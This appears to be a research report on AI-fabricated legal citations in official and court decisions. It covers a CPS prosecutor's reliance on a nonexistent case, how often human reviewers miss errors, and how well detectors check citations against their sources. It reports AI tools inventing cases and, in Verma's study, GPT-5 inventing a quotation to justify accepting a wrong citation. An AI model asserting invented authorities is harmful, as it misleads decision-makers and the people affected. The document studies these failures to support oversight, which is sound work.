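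A second CPS case had the longest gap between an official decision and the first outside check. A boy, now 14, is charged with raping a child under 13 when he himself was 11, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026). In February 2026 his solicitors asked the CPS to review its decision to charge him.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the High Court's judgment. On 21 April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case. Her written reasons relied on *R v J*, a case that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not disclose her reasons until 7 October, 13 days before the hearing, and the boy's lawyers then found the problem.

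Nobody outside the CPS could therefore check the citation for more than five months. By July, the boy had already brought his court challenge without the written reasons. The prosecutor had cited *R v J* three times, as EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) also reports. That gave a senior colleague confirming the decision three chances to notice it.

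The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome, as Rose (2026) also reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. They dismissed the boy's challenge. The link to AI is less certain than the error. Bot Mutiny relays the Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

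A decision to prosecute is an executive decision, not a court ruling, so this case is the most similar of these to an agency's refusal of a benefit. An official decided on paper, a superior approved, and the person affected saw the reasons much later. Most people refused a benefit do not have lawyers who will request the file and look up every authority in it.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that reminding staff is enough. On 3 March 2026 the CPS told the court in the extradition appeal, in writing, that it had reminded its extradition lawyers to check their work, had shared the lessons more widely, and considered the risk of a repeat low. Seven weeks later, the prosecutor wrote the record containing *R v J*. She may never have seen the lessons, and two cases can't show how common the problem is across the CPS, but they do show that the CPS had not fixed it.

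### One fault, thousands of decisions

After the extradition case, CPS managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. That was sensible because one person's bad habits can affect only that person's files. But if a drafting tool is at fault, the agency has to review every decision drafted with it.

Shared faults also make the number of errors vary more. If 10,000 drafts each had an independent 3% chance of error, the number of errors would nearly always be between about 265 and 335. But a tool that applies the wrong rule on "good cause" to everyone who left a job because of changed shifts may get every one of those appeals wrong.

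Repetition can make a fault easier to find. A referee who sees the same strange rule in twenty drafts may question it, and correcting the tool once could then fix all later drafts. That works only if someone sees enough drafts to notice the pattern and can get the tool changed. A claimant sees only one decision, and referees may also miss the pattern if the agency sends each of them only a few scattered files.

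The best-known example of a repeated official error is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved neither a language model nor invented legal authorities. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation to look for welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. The calculation divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

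The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The calculation would show undeclared income during the months without work, and the government could demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to. People who disagreed had to find old payslips or bank records to prove what they had earned.

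When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement over Robodebt in 2021, it put the unlawfully claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. Staff had previously done more of the checking before the government claimed a debt, but Robodebt removed much of that work and left the recipients to find the errors. The case is evidence about automated decisions in general, not about how often language models make mistakes. Robodebt also applied the same faulty formula each time, so an investigator who understood the formula could identify the affected cases. A language model may describe the law correctly in one draft and wrongly in the next, which would make a similar search harder.

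### Do appeals make up for missing checks?

One objection is that legal systems already expect mistakes and provide appeals to correct them. The court cases offer some support. Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings within weeks, the Georgia appeals court cancelled the faulty order, and the two English courts found that the invented cases had changed nothing.

Like the entries in Charlotin's database, these cases include only the errors that someone noticed, so they can't show how often appeals and complaints catch invented authorities. They also involve courts and prosecutors, and lawyers brought most of the challenges, so invented authorities in benefit decisions are likely to be caught less often.

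The formula shows that the miss rate for appeals depends heavily on how many people appeal. Suppose 10% of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal, and 60% of those appeals correct the error. Appeals then correct only 6% of all wrong decisions, a miss rate of 94%, compared with 40% if everyone appealed. In the hypothetical agency with 300 errors, one reviewer who misses 40% would let 120 through, and appeals would reduce that to about 113. Without a reviewer, 282 errors would remain after appeals.

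People with wrong decisions may be more likely to appeal than people with correct ones, and a generous appeal system with free legal help could raise the 10%. An invented authority has the opposite effect, because a claimant who reads that a court has already rejected her argument may reasonably decide that an appeal is pointless.

Even successful appeals come late. The hotel worker might get her benefits after several months, but she would still have to pay rent in the meantime. And an appeal usually corrects one decision, not the system that produced it. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt under the Robodebt scheme. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. An appeal by the government would have led to a more public ruling, but the government accepted its losses and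 kept using income averaging on other people until late 2019.

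## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

The 40% miss rate in the hypothetical agency was an assumption. To measure a real miss rate, someone has to work out the right answer in cases that have already been decided. The most useful measurement comes from Los Angeles. It involves no AI, so it gives a baseline for what busy reviewers miss in ordinary paperwork.

### The Los Angeles audit

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in the plaintiff's favor without a contest. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases. Only 6% of the people sued for debt there respond, so court staff are usually the only ones checking the plaintiff's papers.

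Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 of these cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Debt buyers, companies that buy old debts and sue to collect them, filed all of the cases in 2023 or 2024, and the court granted default judgment in every one.

- 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.
- 10% should have led to a lower sum, because the amounts in the request and the original complaint didn't match.
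- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first, such as an address that no sworn statement supported.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that Los Angeles may issue over a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year. The 4% figure comes from only 188 cases, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 8%.

The court's staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. That is at most 20 seconds per requirement. The four minutes is an estimate from dividing the hours they have each week by the number of requests, since nobody timed the attorneys.

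An audit of granted judgments can't show how often staff miss defects, because it leaves out the defective requests they caught and rejected. Worledge and colleagues avoided this problem for about half of their sample by drawing those cases from requests for judgment, whatever the outcome (the paper gives the size of this group as both 96 and 92). The court had granted all of these requests, including six with a major defect, so the staff caught none of the six. That is a very small number, and reviewers who normally catch a third of such defects would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time.

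### Who decided what the right answers were?

The research team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to write guidelines based on California's debt collection statutes. The team trained law students, who marked each part of each requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or unclear. They took 14.1 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as the court's staff. Three students independently annotated each case, and the majority answer counted as correct. The audit didn't count "unclear" as an error, but the students used it only 11 times in 8,400 answers.

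The usual measure of how far annotators agree is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the students agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when nearly every case passes. On the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, the students agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50 because two people who almost always tick "satisfied" would agree about 84% of the time by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on five of the seven requirements. On the other two, the students passed every case.

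This is decent agreement for legal work, but it leaves the 4% figure for judgments with a major defect somewhat uncertain. The students disagreed in 12% of cases, three times that share, about whether the debt was properly dated and recent enough to sue over. Taking the majority of three votes helps, but the 4% figure would be quite different if a handful of votes had gone the other way.

### Law students with ten minutes a case

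Worledge and colleagues then tested how well people do in better conditions. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes with help from a court attorney, and gave each of them 12 of the audited cases. One group worked without AI but had a printed guide, an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The table shows this group's results on the five requirements for which the cases contained defects.

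| What the reviewer had to check | Annotators' kappa | Defects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt was too old | 0.60 | 32 | 91% | 41% |
| Debtor's last known address | 0.77 | 19 | 68% | 34% |
| Whether the request matched the complaint | 0.61 | 18 | 61% | 46% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 0.50 | 14 | 79% | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 0.65 | 6 | 50% | 12% |

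In total, the students caught 67 of 89 defects and missed 25%. About two thirds of their rejections were false alarms. Some of the misses were requirements the students hadn't answered when time ran out, which the website automatically marked as satisfied.

The students caught 8 of 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment, while the court's staff caught none of 6. It's hard to say how much the extra six minutes contributed to this difference, because the students also had the checklist, knew that researchers were testing them, and were much more willing to reject a case.

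All of these errors are mismatches between documents in the same file, so the reviewers did not have to decide whether a precedent existed or what it held. They also did not face the separate difficulties of reviewing a machine-written answer.

### When do people follow a machine?

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed AI errors, but experiments with public officials do not clearly support it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They ran versions of this test on three groups of 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last made up of civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the groups.

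This offers limited reassurance, because people can follow both too readily. Participants in the second group were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whoever had made the prediction. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious.

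*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar result with Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when they matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. If the same holds for written drafts, a Nevada referee who already thinks the hotel worker quit without good reason will look up a precedent in her favour but accept an invented one against her without checking it.

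Reviewers also have trouble knowing when to overrule a machine. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

All of these results concern predictions and risk scores, and they may not transfer well to generated text. A reviewer can't look up whether a risk score is true but can check the citations in a draft ruling, which ought to make the ruling easier to overrule. The best evidence here on generated recommendations is from the other group of students in Los Angeles, who corrected most of an AI assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

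### Finished drafts and fluent text

A reviewer who starts from a finished draft may also be subject to anchoring, in which a starting point influences a later judgment even when it deserves no weight. Thomson Reuters mentions research that found anchoring among 167 federal magistrate judges. In that study, *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked the judges how much to award a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first had to rule on a meritless motion claiming that the damages were below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear that kind of case. They awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion.

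Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an even stronger anchor because it looks exactly like something a lawyer would write. This is commentary, and the judges in the experiment were reacting to a dollar figure rather than a draft. Still, a draft probably has a broader effect than a number because it determines which issues come up. If the draft treats the hotel worker's appeal as a question of how much notice she gave, the referee may correct every sentence about notice and never ask whether the change to her shifts gave her good cause to leave.

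Fluent writing can also hide errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, including writing judgments, and a committee of experts assessed the results. The experts found "cardinal errors" of legal logic, but one said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They worried that inexperienced lawyers would be fooled.

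The committee caught the errors, but its members were marking an exam, so they read much more suspiciously than a referee would when signing the fortieth draft of the week.

### Rare errors

When a tool is nearly always right, its remaining errors may be harder to catch. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue this in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, using a mathematical model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when choosing what comes next. They represent four kinds of content, including correct legal analysis and fabrication, as vectors. At each step, the model outputs the kind whose vector has the largest dot product with a weighted average of all the content so far.

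The example calculation is based on *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. In the example, the model restates the facts, gives six correct pieces of legal analysis, and then invents a case. A lawyer who spot-checks the opening paragraphs would find them sound and might relax just before the invented case.

The model is a single simplified attention head with vectors that the researchers assigned, so the run of six is not evidence of how long ChatGPT stays reliable. Restrepo and colleagues also assume the claim about the lawyer and do not test it on readers.

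Better evidence about people comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target object in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

If reviewers of legal drafts missed errors at the same rates as people scanning pictures, 35 of the 500 wrong drafts in a batch of 1,000 would get through. With a better tool that got only ten of the 1,000 wrong, three would get through. The better tool is clearly safer, but it makes 50 times fewer errors and lets through only about 12 times fewer, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Reading a judgment is very different from scanning a picture, so the exact ratio means little. But missing a larger share of rare errors is a real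 worry for tools like those Das and colleagues tested, where a bad answer often had only one unsupported claim.

### Time, skill and the cost of opening every source

In Los Angeles, reviewing 30,000 requests a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours. Proper checking, at the 14.1 minutes the annotators needed, would take 7,050. The difference is roughly three full-time employees for the largest trial court in the United States. Time pressure is a serious problem there, but the county could choose to fix it. How much the extra time would help is unclear, because Worledge and colleagues didn't compare unaided reviewers given four minutes with unaided reviewers given ten.

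Checking citations takes longer than comparing two dates. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 verify short excerpts from briefs, it needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. If a person takes five minutes to open a judgment and find the relevant passage, checking a draft with 20 citations takes 100 minutes. The Nevada agency expects the whole review to take 10 to 30 minutes, so the referee will have to choose which sources to open. Even opening all of them would not reveal a controlling case that the draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* points out that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

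Some people don't check AI output at all. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Others may start checking only after they find fabrications. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This could also be because students who check more find more fabrications. But if finding fabrications does teach people to check, fewer people will learn to do so as the tools improve.

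Loss of skill is the cause with the least support so far. Some fear that people who stop researching and writing decisions will lose the ability to judge them. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students, in which early use of AI did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with the trial's co-author Daniel Schwarcz, students who had used AI early did better later without it.

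This is encouraging about learning a new area of law over a short period, but it provides little evidence about a referee who hasn't written a ruling from scratch in five years.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments respond to these problems by requiring a human to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, thinks this can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they give a false sense of security, because the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies let agencies adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise struggle to defend, and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm.

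This could happen in Nevada. The agency can answer critics of the 90% target by saying that a referee signs every ruling, and if a wrong ruling gets through, the referee takes the blame. The signature would then help justify the system without doing much to correct it. Gultekin-Várkonyi raises a similar concern about European law, writing that guarantees of human oversight "risk remaining largely formal".

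Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they use it. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

Green's argument depends heavily on its first premise, which is more plausible for some types of error than for others. People are bad at spotting a wrong risk score, but they can easily look up a citation, so the premise looks too strong for invented citations. It is much more plausible for misrepresented holdings and omissions. Green's conclusion could still hold for invented citations if reviewers don't have time to look them up.

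### Can training and better tools fix review?

The students in Los Angeles had training and time, and still missed a quarter of the defects. This weakens the objection to Green that reviewers do badly because agencies give them little training, no time and poor software, all of which agencies can change.

In the largest test of training, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomised 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. Of these, 1,197 got JudgeGPT, a RAG assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Pakistani law, along with six 90-minute lectures on how to use it and check its output. Another 180 got the tool with a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

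Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, by 6.3% at the median level of exposure, and their appeal rates fell very slightly. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for the treated judges and 42% for the control group. When two experienced Pakistani lawyers repeated some of the comparisons, they agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

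But none of these outcomes measures the number of false citations. A losing party who doesn't notice an invented case won't appeal because of it, and a model grading opinions on clarity and legal reasoning might even give an opinion a higher score for citing one.

The chat logs are more informative about how training works. Judges with the specific training devoted a larger share of their prompts to improving and summarising text, and a smaller share to open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check. Reducing the errors judges have to catch in this way may be more realistic than teaching them to catch more. However, these judges submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 in the group with general training, so they asked more legal questions in total unless the share of such questions was nearly 90% lower.

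The remaining part of the reply to Green is better software. The police experiment suggests that explanations alone won't help much, and Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Links to the underlying evidence worked better in other studies. Worledge and colleagues' own assistant highlights the relevant passage in the case file, and students who used it were 6.0% more accurate than those without it. This result supports the reply, at least for facts that a reviewer can confirm at a glance.

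### How often do reviewers miss legal hallucinations?

*From Process to Evidence* calls the rate at which people catch incorrect output the most critical rate in AI-assisted drafting. There is almost no direct evidence of this rate for legal hallucinations. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives judges, clerks or caseworkers draft rulings containing known false authorities and counts how many they find. The 1,300 brief excerpts in Liu and colleagues' test set would suit such an experiment, but the researchers used them only to test software.

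One trial comes fairly close to measuring how often human reviewers miss AI errors. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) describes how 127 law students each completed six legal tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview model, and two with Vincent, a RAG tool from vLex. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that Vincent produced far fewer hallucinations than o1-preview, and fewer even than students working without AI. vLex has an obvious interest in that result, which also compares only the number of errors under each condition. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many false statements the students spotted and removed as well.

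The earlier example's miss rates of 10% for invented cases and 70% for misrepresented ones therefore remain guesses. The closest measured figure, the 25% from Los Angeles, comes from trained students who used a checklist to look for factual defects in debt cases.

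## How do detectors compare a text with its sources, and what do they miss?

Detectors are easier to test than human reviewers because a researcher can plant known errors in a thousand texts, run the software and count how many it finds. So far, detectors have been good at catching invented cases but inconsistent at catching misrepresented ones. Most of the tests used case citations in American briefs and judgments, so they provide little direct evidence of how well detectors would work on draft rulings on unemployment benefits.

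### One citation, four checks

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example of a real court filing that cited page 322 of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 federal ruling from New York, for this quotation: "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance. The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case is real, but the quotation doesn't appear in it.

The simplest check is a database lookup. Software finds the reference in a collection of judgments and compares the case names, and *Zubulake* (217 F.R.D. 309) passes. A lookup catches non-existent cases and mismatched names, but it doesn't check what the judgment contains. It also needs an actual database, and asking a chatbot whether it remembers a case is no substitute. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and Yin (2026) tested 21 language models without a database, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying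 or completing citations.

Quotation matching also compares the words inside the quotation marks with the text of the judgment. It would catch the *Zubulake* error. But if the lawyer had paraphrased the two sentences without quotation marks, the program would have had nothing to match.

A support test can check the paraphrase. A language model receives the sentence and the cited page, and judges whether the page supports the sentence. This is harder because a page can cover the right topic without supporting the claim. The broader series of *Zubulake* rulings discusses the general idea behind the false quotation, so a model that responds mostly to topic could accept the quotation.

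The most elaborate check uses an agent, a language model that runs a series of searches and decides after each result what to do next. It can look up the case, open the judgment, search for the quotation, read the cited page, and search the web if the database has no copy. It could also search the other *Zubulake* rulings for a better source for the claim.

The table shows which errors each check can catch if it has the full text of the judgment.

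| Error | Lookup | Quotation match | Support test | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Yes | No text to compare | No text to compare | Yes |
| Case name mismatch | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Incorrect pincite | No | If there is a quotation and the text has page numbers | If it receives only the cited page | If the text has page numbers |
| Verbatim misquote | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
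| Content misrepresentation | No | No | Often | Often |

### How well do search agents do?

Liu and colleagues' test set, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are the hand-checked chatbot answers from Dahl and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues set aside 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for testing detectors.

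Their own agent keeps a written record of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt, marks each as correct, false or pending, and updates the record after each search. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt and search both CourtListener, the free archive, and the web. The researchers ran it with several models, and GPT-5 did best. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and similar search tools.

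| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, case name mismatches | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, incorrect pincites | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, verbatim misquotes | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Searching clearly helps, since GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors without it. Of the two agents, GPT-5 found more of the errors but Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms, so neither is clearly better. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

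Liu and colleagues found that recall was lowest on pincite errors for five of the six systems they tested. GPT-5, for example, detected 52.8% of pincite errors and 83.2% of content misrepresentations. Yet their conclusion calls misrepresentation the hardest type to detect in all the systems. Misrepresentation may still be the more serious problem, since a wrong page number rarely changes the result of an appeal.

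The 100% for non-existent citations may also overstate how well the detector works. The percentages in that row fit a total of about 31 citations, and a detector that misses 9% of fakes would catch all 31 about one time in 20. These fakes were also unusually easy to detect, because the researchers cited series of law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series.

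A language model may be the wrong tool for detecting misquotes. Liu and colleagues made the misquotes by replacing one or two words of a genuine quotation with synonyms. Claude Code missed more than a quarter of them, although a plain text search would find them all if it had a clean copy of the judgment. But a plain text search would also flag harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

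Running out of steps caused 36.7% of the GPT-5 agent's misses. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. The agent also wasted steps by repeating lookups in 39.7% of excerpts. These excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Recall on whole documents could therefore be worse unless the software splits them into small pieces and gives each piece its own step limit.

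The agent also found more than ten mistakes that were in the briefs before any errors were planted, including a reference to volume 216 of a reporter that should have been volume 276. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the same project with slightly different figures, suggests that automatic checking may be an increasingly viable way to reduce the burden on courts. The results support that for fake cases and wrong names, but neither agent was reliable at checking page numbers.

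### When a real case is missing from the database

A gap in the database can make a detector flag a real case. The test items included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, many of them identified only by a Westlaw or Lexis number. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and 10.9% for Claude Code.

The better agents kept looking. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, such as a later court document that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often ignored the Westlaw number and searched for the judgment itself. This avoids false alarms, but it can miss a wrong number attached to a real case, which is an error detectors are supposed to find.

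Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues downloaded, 2,854, or about one in ten, were not on CourtListener. The researchers never altered these citations, so the test measures how often agents wrongly flag a real case that they can't find. It doesn't measure how often they would catch a fake case with a plausible Westlaw number, which is what a judge would most want to know.

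Page numbers have the same problem. Official page breaks often come from commercial publishers, and free copies may lack them. Of the judgments the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor pincite results to these gaps. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 caught about half of the wrong pincites and Claude Code almost none, even though both relied on CourtListener and the web.

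Even a better model can't read a judgment it has no access to, so part of the solution is money or public policy. An agency could connect a detector to a commercial database, but people without lawyers usually can't. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, the free database CanLII has generally complete coverage of judgments since 2001, and a tribunal there has described checking an AI citation as "a simple search on CanLII". The same detector could therefore be reliable in one country and a nuisance in another. An agency that cites its own unpublished decisions would also have to supply them to the detector.

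### Does the page support the claim?

Some researchers give the model the source directly, so it doesn't have to search for it. Verma took genuine citations from American court opinions and briefs, changed some of them, and gave 14 model configurations the passage along with the cited page. The models caught 93–100% of the changes when he had replaced the case with an unrelated one. They caught 37–61% in opinions and 52–83% in briefs when he had changed only the page number, so that the page came from the wrong part of the right case.

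One of these altered citations was for the principle that courts must judge statements in context, but the new page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 marked the citation as correct, and its output stated that the page "explicitly says" something about context, followed by a sentence that was not there. About two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined had a similar explanation. This is worse for a reviewer than no explanation, because it supports the original hallucination with a new one.

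Many of these misses would be easy to prevent. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and among those that GPT-5 missed, 92% quoted words that did not appear on the page. Ordinary quotation matching would have caught these before the language model assessed the citation.

Verma tried stricter instructions instead, telling the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because the topic fits. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but it also flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%. The same trade-off appears in all of his results. Under the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations in opinions, but it caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages.

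Detectors are probably better at catching the errors that matter most than these numbers suggest. A citation to the wrong page of the right case is often harmless, since the claim may still be correct. Some of the altered citations may also have been acceptable. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's intended labels 84–88% of the time.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, got much better results with a different test, PARCEL. It contains 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions support about a quarter of the claims. Half contradict the decision they describe, for instance by reversing the outcome or crediting the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. The rest add something the decision doesn't mention, such as a precedent it never cited. Seven models read each full decision and sorted the claims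 into these three groups with 81% to 97% accuracy.

For a detector, the dangerous mistake is to mark a false or unsupported claim as supported. The best model did this with 3.47% of such claims and the worst with 19.21%. The type of claim made a large difference:

- Across all seven models, 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the decision got through.
- For claims that the decision simply didn't mention, the figure was 15.4%.
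- The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 48.76% of the unmentioned ones.

PARCEL is easier than checking a real filing. The model always has the full text of the right decision, so it can't fail because of a poor search or a gap in the database. It also doesn't have to work out which claim in a long paragraph goes with which citation, or find the right page. Half of the claims contain an outright contradiction, which is the easier kind of error to detect.

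There is also reason to doubt the exact scores, because Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models they tested, to extract the real examples on which they based the claims, and apparently to write the claims as well. Gemini scored highest, with 97%, followed by two models with 95% and 94%. The general result therefore doesn't depend on Gemini's role in preparing the test, but the ranking might.

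Some labels are debatable too. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Most models accepted it, and Demir and Canbaz count that as an error because the decision gives only the section number of the offence. They acknowledge that the description is legally accurate, and a lawyer would probably also have accepted it.

PARCEL still suggests that models are better at detecting when a source contradicts a claim than when it doesn't address the claim at all. In the hotel worker's appeal, a detector would be more likely to miss a genuine ruling wrongly cited for a written-notice requirement if the ruling never discussed the requirement than if it expressly rejected it.

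### Comparing names and relationships

A different kind of detector turns both texts into lists of facts and compares the lists. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, designed theirs for RAG systems, where the source is whatever the search program fetched. The software first extracts the entities from each text, such as people, companies, dates and legal provisions. A small language model then extracts relations between them in the form "A did something to B". The detector calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

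Entity grounding: EG = entities in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all entities in the answer

Relation preservation: RP = relations in the answer that match one in the source or question / all relations in the answer

Combined score: CFI = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

The weight α is typically about 0.7, so the entities count for more than the relations.

Suppose the hotel worker is called Reyes and the record of her hearing contains three relations: the Palm Hotel changed Reyes's shifts, Reyes complained to the Palm Hotel, and Reyes resigned on 10 May. An AI tool could summarise these incorrectly in several ways.

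| Draft summary | EG | RP | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes complained to the Palm Hotel and resigned on 10 June. | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.62 |
| The Palm Hotel complained to Reyes, who resigned on 10 May. | 3/3 | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| Reyes resigned on 10 May. | 2/2 | 1/1 | 1.00 |

The summary with the wrong date gets the lowest score. The one that reverses who complained to whom could do Reyes far more harm, but it scores higher because all the names and dates are right. The last summary gets a perfect score even though it leaves out both facts that might give her good cause to quit. An answer that repeats only part of the source will always do well on these measures.

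The approach has a practical advantage because each flag identifies a particular name or relation missing from the source. A referee can check "10 June does not appear in the record" in seconds, whereas with only a similarity score, she would have nothing specific to look up.

Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph on 550 questions about commercial leases and 550 about appeal court opinions, pairing correct answers with false ones. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. HalluGraph scored 0.94 on the leases and 0.84 on the opinions. A standard support model scored 0.92 and 0.69, so HalluGraph helped mainly with case law.

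An agency can't tell from the AUC how many errors would get through, because that depends on the score at which the detector raises a flag. The researchers also used synthetic false answers, which they made by swapping names and other entities or by adding contradictions. A detector built around entities should be good at finding swapped ones. In their tests, entity grounding alone reached an AUC of 0.87, and adding relations raised it only to 0.89. To catch an answer that uses all the right names but overstates the holding, the detector would have to rely mostly on relations, its weaker part.

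The extraction step can also fail. On leases with more convoluted clauses, the AUC fell to 0.85 because the software missed entities and gave correct answers lower scores. On short general-knowledge texts, with about six entities each, the detector did worse than guessing. All of the researchers work at Devoteam, a technology consultancy, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

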